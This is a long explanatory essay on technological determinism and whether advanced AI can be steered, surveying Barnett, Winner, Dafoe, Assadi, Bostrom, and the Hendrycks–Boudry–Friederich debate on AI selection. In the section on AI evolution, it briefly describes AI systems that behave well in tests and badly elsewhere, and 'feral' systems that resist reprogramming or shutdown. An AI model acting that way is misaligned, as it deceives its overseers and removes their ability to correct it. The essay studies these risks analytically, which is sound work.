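# Have humans ever controlled the course of intelligence, and can advanced AI be steered?

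## The claim, and what control would mean

Technological determinism is a family of views on which technology develops by its own logic, or shapes society more than people's choices do. Some researchers and company founders apply this idea to artificial intelligence (AI). They hold that more capable AI will arrive whatever anyone decides, and that laws, treaties and pauses can at most delay it. Critics answer that societies have refused and redirected technologies before. The dispute is part of an older and broader question about whether humans have ever directed the growth of intelligence, first in their own species and now in machines.

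Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the bluntest recent case for determinism in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that, "to a first approximation", physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the future course of civilisation, so humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever people now choose. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, rather than a ship's captain who picks a destination and avoids the storms. Barriers across the stream would only delay the water's arrival at the valley floor. The three founded Mechanize, which builds simulated work tasks, sells them to leading AI laboratories for training models, and aims eventually to enable the automation of all valuable work. In *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (2025), they put their potential market, the world's wages, at around $60 trillion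 a year. They therefore stand to gain if people believe their argument, which is a reason to check it but doesn't refute it.

The argument rests on what they call the tech tree. Each invention needs earlier ones (no telescope without ground lenses, no electric light without a way to generate electricity), so nature largely determines the order of discovery. They cite inventions that several people made independently at about the same time, and isolated civilisations that arrived at similar techniques. They also address two obvious counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. They say nuclear power nearly ended in the United States because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric plants could do almost the same job at almost the same price. Cloning, they say, would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive edge, and only about one generation has passed since it became feasible.

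The claim they end up defending is therefore narrower than the stream image suggests. They argue that societies may be able to delay or regulate a technology, but cannot forgo it for good if it promises its adopters a fast and very large gain in wealth or military power. They place AI that fully replaces workers in this class. A manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present, whereas a vacuum cleaner still needs a person in the room.

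Even the narrower claim has two weaknesses. It can become circular, because anybody can say that a technology societies refused for a long time did not have overwhelming enough advantages. The claim therefore needs some way of telling in advance which technologies qualify. The word "roughly" is also too vague. Two futures in which machines do all the work might count as roughly the same and still differ in who owns the machines, whether the machines do what their operators want, and whether the change takes ten years or a hundred. Those differences are what most people who want to steer AI care about, and evidence on which inventions appear, and in what order, does not settle them.

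### Autonomous technology and its critics

Little of this is new except the optimism, which the best-known older writers did not share. Swer (2023), in *‘Blessed are the breadmakers … ’*, divides technological determinism into optimistic and critical forms. Barnett and his co-founders fit the optimistic form because they tell their readers to be glad about full automation.

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, who later wrote the novel *Erewhon*, sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to a New Zealand newspaper, *The Press*. He described machines as a new kingdom of life, shaped by their usefulness to people as animals are shaped by natural selection, and concluded that humans were "creating our own successors". He predicted that people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, well fed and on the whole kindly treated. He proposed destroying every machine at once,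 and argued that if anyone called this impossible, the objection itself proved that servitude had begun. The letter is at least half a joke, but people still make that last argument seriously about AI. It is weaker than it seems, because a society that cannot abolish all its machines may still have a good deal of say over which ones it builds.

The French thinker Jacques Ellul gave the idea its twentieth-century form. By *la technique* he meant all the efficient methods that people have rationally worked out in every field of activity, and he held that these methods as a whole had become autonomous and obeyed their own laws. The political theorist Langdon Winner took Ellul's phrase as the starting point for *Autonomous Technology* (1977), a survey of the belief that technology has slipped out of human direction. Winner found versions of this belief in the physicist Werner Heisenberg, the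 economist John Kenneth Galbraith and the philosopher Martin Heidegger. He also found it in Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who used it to partly excuse the crimes of the Nazi regime. Winner called the belief bizarre on its surface but thought it worth explaining. He came to prefer the label "technological drift" for the modern condition, by which he meant that people develop many technologies, each for narrow reasons, and these then interact in ways that no person or institution anticipated.

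A later generation of historians and sociologists objected to this way of talking about technology. Allan Dafoe, who wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, described their reaction in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. When these scholars examined the development of the bicycle or the aeroplane, they found people with interests and ideas, rival visions of what the thing was for, and many dead ends. Nothing had ordained the bicycle's final shape. Their position is called social constructivism, the view that people's interests, ideas and decisions settle which technologies arise and what form they take.

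Determinism also drew a political objection. Dotson (2015) treats its antidemocratic slant as well recognised among scholars of technology, and is concerned with how citizens come to believe that certain technologies are obligatory or unavoidable. People who think a technology is coming anyway have little reason to argue about it, let alone vote on it. Dafoe replies that a naive picture of what is possible also hurts campaigners, because they will put their effort where some counterpressure cancels it. He also thinks the constructivists won the argument too easily. As a doctoral student at Cornell, he heard that determinism was a straw man that nobody serious defended. That claim is hard to maintain now that Barnett and his colleagues have explicitly defended determinism.

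### Three theses

The claim that "we never controlled it" can mean several things, and people switch between them without noticing. The weakest version is that nobody intended the growth of intelligence so far. No one planned the evolution of the human brain or designed the build-up of language, writing and science. A stronger version is that nobody has controlled technological change. The version that matters for policy is that nobody can steer advanced AI.

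Even if nobody intended the growth of intelligence, some people may have controlled particular technologies, because an ability that arose without a plan can be used to plan. Nobody designed the human hand, but potters use their hands to give pots the shape they choose.

If nobody has ever controlled technological change, that is a fact about the past and the institutions past societies had. The economist Robert Heilbroner, whom Winner quotes, thought technological determinism was the problem of one historical epoch, in which technical change had been unleashed while the agencies that might guide it were still rudimentary. If Heilbroner was right, control was lacking because those agencies were weak, and agencies can improve. They can also fail to improve, and AI might be harder to guide than any earlier technology, so even a society that had managed its other technologies well could be unable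 to steer it. The past record is relevant, but it takes a further argument to get from "has not been controlled" to "cannot be controlled". The same gap matters for the computer scientist Richard Sutton's case for succession, the passing of power and resources from humans to AI systems or to AI-augmented humans.

### Control, influence and steering

Control, strictly speaking, is the ability to foresee an outcome, bring it about or prevent it, and keep it that way against opposition. Each part of the definition is needed. A lottery winner gets the desired outcome but did not control the draw. A government that bans a drug does not control it if dealers still sell it in every city.

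Influence is weaker than control. It means changing the timing, form or effects of an outcome without being able to determine the outcome itself. It can be accidental, as when a war speeds up work on a machine that later has peaceful uses. Steering means deliberately shifting a development towards a chosen outcome, and it can succeed in part.

Barnett and his co-authors deny that humanity controls its technological future, but they accept in their stream metaphor that barriers delay the water, and delay is influence. If people build a barrier so that some protective measure will be ready before the water arrives, the delay is also steering, and it may be all they wanted. Saying that regulation will "only" delay AI assumes that time has little value, which is a separate claim and needs its own defence.

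Winner offers a plausible explanation for why the debate so often treats anything short of full control as helplessness. He argues that Western thought about technology has borrowed its idea of power from the relation of master and slave, in which one side commands and the other obeys. It makes little use of other political ideas, such as participation and authority founded on consent. By the master's standard, almost nobody controls anything large. No government controls its economy in that sense, yet few people conclude that economic policy makes no difference.

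In *Are We Losing Control?*, the engineer Edward A. Lee argues that humans cannot lose control of technology because they never had it, but that they can still steer it. The stream image leaves out this combination. After some forty years of writing software, Lee sees engineers as agents of mutation in a Darwinian process, in which the tools they inherit and the users they attract shape the product more than their own decisions do. He borrows an example from the philosopher Alain, in which Breton boatbuilders copy older boats but nobody copies a boat that sank, so one could say that the sea fashions the boats. Lee expects little from bans on particular technologies, but he recommends incentives, penalties and public education because gentle nudging can redirect even a supertanker. His position is coherent, though his evidence is mostly experience and analogy.

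Lee also asks who "we" are, and finds it absurd to speak of 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything. What control means depends on who is meant to have it. An engineer can refuse a job, but the employer will probably hire someone else. A firm can decline to build a product, but its rivals can still build it. A state has laws, police and budgets, but its laws mostly apply only within its borders. No body can make and enforce decisions for all of humanity, although states can sometimes bind themselves by agreement.

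Barnett and his co-authors move between these meanings. "We" is the human race when they write that we do not control our technological trajectory, but it is a company or a group of developers when they write that the only real choice is whether to hasten the revolution "ourselves" or wait for others to begin it. The reasoning may be sound for one such group, since others may well build what it declines to build. But that doesn't show that all the groups together, or the governments above them, also lack a choice. Whether they do depends mainly on whether they could act together.

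### Chosen acts and unchosen totals

Morning traffic in an ordinary city has the same structure. Drivers choose to drive, when to leave and which road to take. Engineers choose the timing of the lights, and employers choose when work begins. The jam at half past eight results from all these choices, though nobody chose it and most people in it would rather it weren't there. The city can change the traffic by charging for the use of roads or building a tram line, but the results may not be as planned. Widening a road, for example, may bring out drivers who used to stay at home. Influencing traffic is easy and steering it is possible, but control in the strict sense is rare.

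Dafoe makes a similar point about history in general, which he says is not the sum of everyone's efforts. A system can resist a push with less, equal, or greater force, so it matters a great deal where one pushes.

Winner cites Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland who took up the snowmobile in the 1960s. They chose it deliberately to make herding faster, and it did let them complete the annual round-up in a single operation. But it also had effects they had not chosen. Herders gave up the winter practices that had kept them close to their animals, and tame reindeer went wild. Fertility fell, possibly because the mechanised drives strained pregnant females. Many families could not afford the machines, sold their stock and left herding, and a highly egalitarian society very quickly became unequal. Pelto concluded that neither a purely technological nor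 a purely cultural explanation of these changes was adequate.

### Why the scale of observation matters

Dafoe believes that scholars' conclusions about technology differ with the scale at which they study it. Those who use close-up methods, such as ethnography or the detailed history of one invention, tend to conclude that individuals, ideas and decisions matter most. Those who study long periods and whole societies tend towards determinism. Similarly, someone who interviews drivers will hear about their choices, while someone who counts cars for a year will find a peak every working day, whoever is driving. Dafoe calls the pattern in the scholarship a robust finding. The correlation does not show that the method produces the conclusion, since scholars who already believe in large impersonal forces may prefer large-scale methods. In either case, a scholar's method is a good predictor of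 their conclusion.

Dafoe draws an analogy to a science of waves. One group of researchers studies how wind ruffles the water. Another throws stones and measures the ripples. A third researcher, whom the others think a crank, has travelled the world and reports that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead and lowest when the Moon is at the horizon. She cannot explain how the Moon would move water. The others are right to ask her for a mechanism, but they should not dismiss the pattern because she lacks one, since the Moon does raise the tides. Wind and stones still make waves even though she is right about the tides. For technology, Dafoe proposes military and economic competition as the missing mechanism, a theory he calls military–economic adaptationism.

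Brey (2003) had described much the same gap from another direction. He observed that detailed studies of technology use concepts that are hard to connect with those of modernity theory, the large-scale theorising about modern society, and that much of this theorising is abstract, speculative and untested. His complaint is a useful check on the tide analogy, because a claim about a large pattern is credible only once somebody has measured the pattern. Unlike the Moon observer, many grand theorists of technology had not done so.

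A detailed history of one laboratory is therefore weak evidence that its researchers were free of outside pressure, and a smooth curve over two centuries is weak evidence that nobody along the way had a choice. Theories of competition, experiments, population data, statistics of invention, case studies and the recent record of AI policy each describe people at a different scale, so a count of findings for and against determinism would mostly reflect how many came from each method.

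## How competition can produce outcomes nobody chose

Historians of technology are known for remarking that a new technology merely opens a door and forces nobody to do anything. Dafoe replies that competition then forces people through the door. This is, in essence, his theory of military–economic adaptationism, and he repeated the reply to 80,000 Hours.

When a technology first appears, groups are free to use it or ignore it. Once one group uses it to gain wealth or military strength, its neighbours must either adopt it too or lose resources to that group, gradually or in a single war. Either way the technology spreads, because the groups that refuse it either change their minds or shrink. This can happen without anyone wanting every group to use it. The first adopters may only have wanted to win a border dispute, and their neighbours may have adopted it only to defend themselves.

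### Layers of selection

Dafoe describes several layers at which ways of living succeed or fail. At the bottom are individuals. Whether two people make a new kind of art depends on their own ideas and tastes. If they want their art to be everywhere, they enter a cultural layer, where other people have to like it or at least tolerate it. They will also need money, so they face economic competition. Above that is military competition, since a society that cannot defend itself eventually loses the means to pay for anything. Dafoe puts the natural environment at the top, because a society can defeat all its rivals and still exhaust the land it depends on.

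The higher layers leave many choices open. The shape of bicycles probably never decided whether a state survived, so the riders and manufacturers whom the constructivists studied could argue about it. States had far less choice about artillery. If Dafoe is right, people have less choice about a technology the more it matters to competition at the higher layers.

Dafoe argues that military competition affects people's choices even in peacetime, because they act on threats before the threats arrive. He agrees that a scholar who studies daily life will seldom see this competition at work, since wars are rare and hardly anyone thinks about invasion when choosing a tool. He calls acting in advance "vicarious selection", a term he borrows from a historian of aerospace design. Engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel, where a failure does little harm, instead of building one aeroplane after another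 to see which ones crash. Governments and firms likewise imagine what a rival could do to them, and change course in advance.

His example is the historian Thomas Hughes's account of British electricity. Britain long had small, locally controlled power systems, which Hughes thought suited the country's idea of democracy. They lasted until their costs became excessive, and the strain of war helped push the country towards a national grid.

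Anticipation explains a lot, but it also makes the theory harder to test. If a country modernises its army in peacetime, Dafoe can say that its leaders foresaw a threat, but a critic can say that they believed in military greatness or capitalism and would have done the same without one. Dafoe admits that this is a methodological problem. People can also anticipate wrongly. Engineers check wind tunnel results against real flights, but a ministry may never find out whether its rival would have built the weapon the ministry feared. People who would profit from a technology also have a reason to exaggerate how far a country would fall behind without it.

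### How long a community can refuse

Suppose groups with 1% of the world's resources take up a new practice that makes their resources grow 1% a year faster than everyone else's, and nobody copies them. The ratio of their resources to everyone else's starts at 1 to 99 and multiplies by 1.01 each year. They hold half of all resources when the ratio reaches 1 to 1, which takes ln 99 ÷ ln 1.01 years, or about 460. If the advantage is 10% a year, it takes ln 99 ÷ ln 1.1 years, or about 48.

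The same arithmetic can be used to work out how long a single community can hold out. If two neighbours start with equal strength and only one adopts the practice, the other can keep refusing until the adopter is stronger by some factor, which depends on terrain, allies and weapons.

| Yearly growth advantage | Years for the practice to go from 1% to half of all resources | Years until the adopter is 3 times as strong | Years until the adopter is 10 times as strong |
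|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 4,600 | about 1,100 | about 2,300 |
| 1% | about 460 | about 110 | about 230 |
| 10% | about 48 | about 12 | about 24 |

A good natural barrier, such as the sea that helped Tokugawa Japan do without firearms for about two centuries, moves a community from the third column to the fourth and roughly doubles the time it has. Reducing the adopters' advantage has a much larger effect. A tax, sanction or trade barrier that cut their advantage from 10% a year to 1% would extend the time from 48 years to 460, even if it stopped nobody from using the practice.

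In real cases, imitation and conquest make a practice spread faster than growth alone would, while an advantage that shrinks as more groups adopt the practice slows its spread. The calculation still suggests a way to avoid the circularity in Barnett and his co-founders' argument that societies cannot permanently forgo a technology that promises its adopters a fast and very large gain. If they estimated the technology's growth advantage beforehand, their claim would become a prediction with a rough date, which could turn out wrong.

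### Agriculture as an unchosen future

If this process determines where the world ends up, the result is what Guive Assadi calls an evolutionary future, in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. He uses the term in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper he wrote at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute.

The definition excludes some outcomes one might expect it to cover. A government that deliberately sets up a market has chosen competition, so the outcome isn't evolutionary in his sense. A compromise that leaves everybody a little unhappy also counts as chosen, as long as the powerful actors at the start would have settled for it. An evolutionary future also need not be bad. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he adds that the test depends on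 the preferences of the actors at the start, not those of the people who end up living with the outcome. The latter will probably approve of it, since competition tends to favour those whose preferences suit their circumstances.

Assadi's historical case is the rise of agriculture. Farming yields more food than hunting and gathering on the same land, so farmers could support larger populations. When growing populations led them to fight foragers over land, the farmers tended to win. The foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves, and after thousands of years nearly everyone lived in a farming society. The geographer Jared Diamond called the adoption of agriculture the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody made the decision. Stone Age people could not have coordinated across continents or known what farming would lead to.

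He thinks most of them would have decided against it, since early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than foragers. He relies on the anthropologists Clark Spencer Larsen and Patricia Lambert for this claim. Dafoe similarly thinks the health and welfare of the median person probably declined between the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

Most of the direct evidence about health comes from skeletons. Anthropologists compare bones from before and after a region took up farming, looking for shorter adults, decayed teeth, pitted skulls, and grooves in the tooth enamel that form when illness or hunger interrupts a child's growth. These signs are hard to interpret. Bone takes time to react to disease, so a person who dies of an infection within a week leaves unmarked bones, while a person who survives it may carry the marks for life. A cemetery with more marked skeletons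 could come from a sicker population or from one that survived its illnesses better. Cemeteries also show only who died, and a fast-growing population buries more children partly because it has more of them. The findings also vary by place and crop.

Declining health wouldn't have stopped farming from spreading, because a population can grow quickly even if its members are shorter and sicker, as long as enough of their children live to have children. The title of Lambert's article, *Health versus Fitness*, refers to this contrast between health and reproductive success.

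Researchers also disagree about how farming spread. The competitive explanation fits better if farmers and their descendants moved into new land and displaced the people there than if foragers saw their neighbours farming and chose to adopt it. Assadi cites a 1991 genetic study of Europe by Robert Sokal and colleagues to support the view that farmers moved, and calls competition "at least a plausible interpretation" of such results. In the interview with Hear This Idea, he says some people think ancient DNA has since supported this view, but he also allows that the example may be wrong and that farming may have been the better life.

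How much that would hurt his case depends on which claim he wants the example to support. Whether or not farmers were healthier, no person or council chose agriculture for the species, and none could have. The stronger claim, that almost no one would have chosen it, depends on the health evidence. It also depends on what foragers would have been willing to give up for a larger and more reliable food supply, which we have to guess because they left no written records.

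### Three ways out

Assadi thinks an evolutionary future needs the absence of three things, any one of which might allow people to choose instead.

A world government could do it by holding a monopoly on legitimate force everywhere. It could ban a practice that gives its users an edge, and there would be no rival state to take advantage of the ban. Such a government might form gradually, as national elites cede power to international bodies, or one country might conquer the rest. He argues that conquest is conceivable because the Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. A similar acceleration, he suggests, might take a country from 15%, roughly the position of China or the United States, to 95%. That looks too high, because Britain's rise multiplied the ratio of its output to everyone else's by about 17, and the same multiplication would take a country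 from 15% to only about 75%. That might be enough to conquer the world, but the other countries would still have a quarter of world output and, presumably, nuclear weapons.

No state has ever ruled the whole world. A world state that lasted a million years would still cover only a small part of the time the Earth can support life. It would also be dangerous. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who feared that a global totalitarian state could stagnate for ever because it would have no rivals to fall behind.

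The second way to escape this kind of competition is strong coordination among the competitors. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, were at risk of overfishing their waters. They limited the number of licences, divided the area into numbered spots, drew lots for them, and moved along one spot each day so that everybody had a turn at the best places. They monitored and enforced the rules themselves, with no outside power to compel them.

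States find this harder than fishers do, for reasons Assadi takes largely from the political scientist James Fearon. One is that states have private information they can't safely reveal. The United States, for example, might struggle to prove that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike without showing an enemy how to destroy them. Another is that states can't bind themselves to keep an agreement. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and they divide the disputed resources accordingly. With 60% of the resources, the stronger country becomes stronger still and can make new demands.

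Better technology might help with both problems. Countries could place large deposits with a third party and forfeit them if they cheat, or they could jointly build machines that enforce a treaty. But a programming contest in 2015 showed how such a machine might fail. Entrants had to write software that appeared to verify the dismantling of nuclear warheads honestly but secretly passed fakes. The winner's program changed the number of bytes under analysis, so an object with very little fissile material registered as a genuine warhead. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to coordinate almost perfectly by showing each other their code. Assadi doubts this, because the inner workings of a large neural network may be about as opaque to the network as a brain is to its owner.

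If defence is much easier than attack, people can ignore their competitors and still decide their own future, so they need neither a government nor an agreement. The Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean may be an example. They could go on foraging, however much less productive it was than farming, for as long as farmers had no ships that could reach them. Over tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe may separate groups of galaxies so completely that none can attack another, which would protect whoever is still there by then.

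### A lower bound and its premise

Assadi turns the three escapes into a formula:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He deliberately puts no numbers into it. If someone gives each of the three escapes a 30% chance of working, given that the earlier ones failed, the chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. That person should therefore put the probability of an evolutionary future at 34% or more. A 10% chance that humanity first goes extinct or loses power to uncontrolled AI would reduce this figure proportionally, to about 31%.

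The probabilities in the formula are conditional, which is easy to overlook. If states refuse to form a world government because they distrust each other, the same distrust makes strong coordination less likely, and the second probability should reflect that. An optimist also needs more confidence than a pessimist. To get the bound down to 5%, an optimist would have to give each escape about a 63% chance, even after the others had failed. The paper is meant to show that dismissing the possibility requires quite confident beliefs about the future.

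This argument assumes that an evolutionary future is certain without any of the three escapes. Assadi states this assumption openly, but his paper also gives reasons to doubt it. He observes that technology has recently changed so fast that no institution has time to take over the world before the conditions that favoured it are gone. By the arithmetic above, a practice with a 1% advantage needs centuries to spread by growth alone, and few conditions now last that long. He expects competition to regain its influence if technological change slows down, which may well happen but isn't certain.

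Competition could also lead to an outcome that people would have chosen. Assadi says that today's world contains many good things and is largely the result of evolutionary processes. Explaining his definition to Hear This Idea, he said that he focuses more on whether anybody can choose the outcome than on whether they would have picked it. This focus makes the premise easier to accept, because a world without coordination or safety from rivals is close to a world without collective choice. It also makes the conclusion less alarming, because an unchosen future might be a good one.

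The three escapes also come in degrees. A few partial treaties and a moderate advantage for defenders might together protect a good deal of choice, even though none of them is "strong". The formula is also based on the premise that competition wins when all three escapes are missing. Someone who thinks there is only an even chance of that should halve the bound to about 17%, which is still a lot.

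Life today doesn't look much like a struggle for survival, and the economist Robin Hanson calls this period the dreamtime. Economies are growing faster than populations, so people can keep beliefs and habits that bring no competitive benefit, and they can choose to have few children. In the interview, Assadi argues that this may end. The laws of physics presumably limit how efficiently we can grow food or cool a room, and economic growth must slow as technology approaches those limits. If the population keeps growing after that, incomes will fall back towards subsistence. He regards future population growth as an open question. Some people argue that groups with very large families, such as the Amish, must eventually make up most of the population, but he recommends a demographic paper that disputes this. He thinks a population explosion is more likely among digital minds, because anyone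 could copy them at will.

### What competition could eliminate

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already asked what such a population might be like. He argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution has served life well so far and will continue to do so. He thinks past success is weaker evidence for this view than it appears. If life died out on 99.9% of planets before any creature there could think about its origins, the thinkers on the remaining planets would still look back on an unbroken history of success.

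Even if past success was inevitable, it would not guarantee a good future. He describes two ways complexity and wealth could grow while people lose everything they value.

In one scenario Bostrom describes, people learn to split uploads, which are computer emulations of scanned human brains, into separate working parts. An upload that needs its accounts done rents time on a specialist arithmetic module instead of knowing any arithmetic. Later it rents its language too, and finally it hires an executive module to make its personal decisions. Some uploads prefer to keep their minds whole, but they are less efficient, so the others outcompete them. The result may be a society richer and more intricate than any before it, but with no conscious beings. Bostrom considers this a catastrophe because nobody would be there to benefit, not because machines would have replaced biological humans.

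In his other scenario, the workers remain conscious but have given up humour, love, games, music and friendship. People enjoy these things because the enjoyment was useful to their ancestors, but it may not be useful to their successors. Competition might favour endless repetitive labour that improves the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

Animals and people put on many extravagant displays, such as the peacock's tail, because a display that only the fit can manage is a reliable sign of fitness. Bostrom grants that music and wit might survive competition for the same reason, but he doubts that anyone can count on it. Much display in nature serves sexual selection, which uploaded minds that copy themselves would not need. Lenders already prefer bank statements to expensive watches, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would make display even less useful. Some displays,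 such as gang violence, have little worth anyway.

He also distinguishes two ways to lose the contest. Beings who care about more than efficiency might lose their resources and die out, or they might survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards zero. Strict property rights could prevent the first outcome but not the second, because competitors would reach unclaimed resources first. He considers the second outcome a disaster too, because others would have consumed resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. This is a problem for the defensive escape, since a strong defence can save a community and still leave the rest of the universe to whoever expands fastest.

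Bostrom thinks people could change what competition rewards, since laws and customs already affect who prospers. He prefers taxes to bans, because a society that taxed outsourcing and subsidised whole minds could still use specialist modules where they bring the greatest return. But if a single country taxed its most efficient activities, it would lose ground to countries that didn't, and selection would resume between countries. He concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, such as a world government.

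Bostrom's conclusion is stricter than Assadi's, but the two are closer than they seem, because an agreement that permanently bound every state would effectively be a singleton. Bostrom imagines that some whole minds might survive without a plan for the whole world by making permanent alliances with the winning side in a future conflict, but he describes the resulting alliance as effectively a singleton too.

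He says he isn't predicting either scenario. He sees no strong reason to believe that the qualities people value will make their owners lose the competition, or that they won't. If consciousness is useful for difficult work, or if a human-like combination of abilities is efficient, competition would preserve what he fears it would eliminate. Nobody yet knows whether either is true, so his argument gives a reason not to trust competition but doesn't show how likely a bad outcome is.

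### Whether AI systems will evolve

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems and make them selfish. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich set out his argument and then answer it.

Hendrycks starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated in 1970. The individuals in a population must differ from each other. Their differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce. And these differences in success must be heritable, so that the offspring of successful parents tend to succeed too. Natural selection takes place wherever all three conditions hold, even if the individuals are not living things.

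According to Hendrycks, AI development meets the conditions for selection. There are many AI systems, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones into later systems. He argues that selection in nature usually produces selfishness, and that altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as when it benefits relatives or when others return the favour. He doubts that these circumstances would hold for AI systems that surpass humans in every aspect of thought. Such systems could also copy themselves far faster than any organism, so harmful traits might develop before anyone could respond.

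Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's conditions but deny that much follows, because many processes that meet these minimal conditions hardly resemble evolution in nature. They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In a textbook case, offspring inherit from a few parents with small copying errors, and the population improves by many small steps. AI development departs from this pattern because companies borrow ideas from their competitors, which mixes the lines of descent, and engineers can replace a whole design at once. It's also unclear whether variation would come from copying errors or from engineers' deliberate changes.

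Most important, people with some foresight do the selecting. For this reason Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to domestication. A breeder who lets only the gentlest dogs reproduce can select as ruthlessly as nature does and still produce gentle dogs. AI developers could likewise favour obedience and a lack of aggression. In their view, a fierce market need not change this, because people choose between the competing products, so the selection isn't blind. They also explore a comparison with aviation and nuclear energy, two other risky technologies that developed under human direction.

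The comparison with breeding is convincing up to a point, but it assumes the breeder can see the trait that matters. A dog's tendency to bite eventually shows. A developer sees how an AI system behaves in tests and with customers, and may keep a system that behaves well there and badly elsewhere. Developers also compete with each other. If a less obedient system earned more money, a firm willing to sell it could outgrow a firm that wasn't, and selection would then operate among firms. Bostrom's argument about countries has the same form, and it applies even if every engineer is sensible. How strong it is depends on whether customers, courts and regulators make disobedience unprofitable, and to a large extent they can.

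Boudry and Friederich concede that the comparison with domestication would no longer hold if superintelligent AI systems were to "go feral", reproducing without human supervision. The systems best at staying alive and eliminating their competitors would then leave the most copies, and they would resist anyone who tried to reprogram them or switch them off. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could gravely endanger human societies, but they dispute whether ordinary commercial development would lead to this outcome.

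So the disagreement is about who decides which systems get copied. As long as people decide, and can tell what they are copying, selection is one way they steer. Boudry and Friederich also set aside a separate worry, instrumental convergence, which is the argument that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, whether or not it evolved. Even if the comparison with domestication eases the worry Hendrycks raises, it doesn't address instrumental convergence.

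### How strong the pressure is

Each of these arguments shows that something could happen and lists the conditions under which it would. The arithmetic guarantees that a practice takes over if it has a lasting advantage and nothing blocks it. But it doesn't show whether a particular technology gives its users an edge of 10% a year, 1%, or none at all. The political scientist Samuel Bagg makes a related point. He thinks it quite likely that Darwinian principles apply to society in some form, but he denies that social scientists would therefore have to change their practices substantially, since they would still have to find out what happened and why.

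Most accounts of why countries adopt new technology focus on domestic conditions. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that leaders also promote adoption partly to avoid attack or coercion by other countries, and that the structure of the international system affects how much competition they face. If they are right, governments have less room to refuse a technology when rivalry is intense, and a government that can reduce the rivalry can indirectly give itself more choice.

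Dafoe himself told 80,000 Hours that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era. His interviewer had asked whether fear of invasion really shapes city design or housing policy in Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours. Dafoe replied that the pressure is still there, because politicians can still argue powerfully for domestic reform by claiming that their country is losing ground to an adversary. That is probably true, but the argument can persuade people even when it is wrong, so its political success doesn't show how great the danger is.

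Governments respond differently even to real dangers. Japan after 1868 and China under the Qing dynasty both faced stronger foreign powers. In *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, Haym and Motin (2025) ask why Japan modernised its state while China failed to, and argue that states are not equally able to adopt the practices that work best elsewhere. Dafoe's mechanism allows for both outcomes, since a society under pressure can adapt or lose its resources to others. The mechanism can explain why modern armies and industries spread across the world, but why Japan built them sooner than China did depends on what each country's rulers believed and were able to carry out.

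## Experiments that rerun evolution, culture and machine learning

Researchers can start several copies of a process from the same point and compare where they end up, using bacteria, music listeners or neural networks. Nobody can do this with history, for example to find out whether China might have modernised before Japan in the nineteenth century. If the reruns always end in the same place, the choices made along the way had little effect on the outcome. Researchers can also measure how much people understand about something while they are improving it. If techniques improve without anyone understanding them, people may have had less control over their technology than they suppose.

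### Better wheels, same understanding

Cumulative culture is the build-up of knowledge and techniques over generations beyond what one person could invent. In 2019, Maxime Derex and three colleagues published an experiment testing whether this build-up requires understanding. They asked 140 students in Lille to improve a wheel that rolled down a one-metre sloping track. The wheel had four spokes, each carrying a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, so 20,736 (12⁴) different wheels were possible.

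The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia and the position of its centre of mass. Placing the weights near the hub lowers the moment of inertia, so the wheel spins up more easily. Putting more weight at the top and front moves the centre of mass higher and further forward, which gives the wheel a better start. Moving a weight outwards to improve the start also raises the moment of inertia, so the fastest wheel is a compromise between the two.

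The students worked in chains of five. Each had five tries and then passed their last two wheels, with the speeds, to the next person. Afterwards each student judged which wheel in each of ten pairs would roll faster. In the 14 chains that passed on only wheels and speeds, the first students' last wheels averaged 123.6 metres an hour. By the fifth student the average was 145.7, and the best possible speed was about 154. The average test score was 4.60 out of ten for the first students and 4.47 for the fifth.

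In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a short written theory. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both principles, and 18 received one that covered neither. Students who had read about one principle mostly built wheels that fitted it, and they understood the other principle less well than students who had read nothing.

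The students scored above chance and tried sensible wheels far more often than silly ones, so these results don't show that they were working blindly. In *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, Derex and Boyd say they claimed only that a technology can improve without its users understanding it any better, not that reasoning plays no role.

The experiment is also weaker evidence of helplessness than it may appear. The researchers chose the goal, and every student saw a speed after every try. The chains were steering, because they moved deliberately towards a chosen outcome, even though the students couldn't have explained the mechanism. They lacked the foresight that control requires, which matters most when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives the example of people who prepare manioc by steps whose purpose they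 don't know. The recipe works until an ingredient runs out or the surroundings change, and then somebody has to know why each step is there.

### The case for technical reasoning

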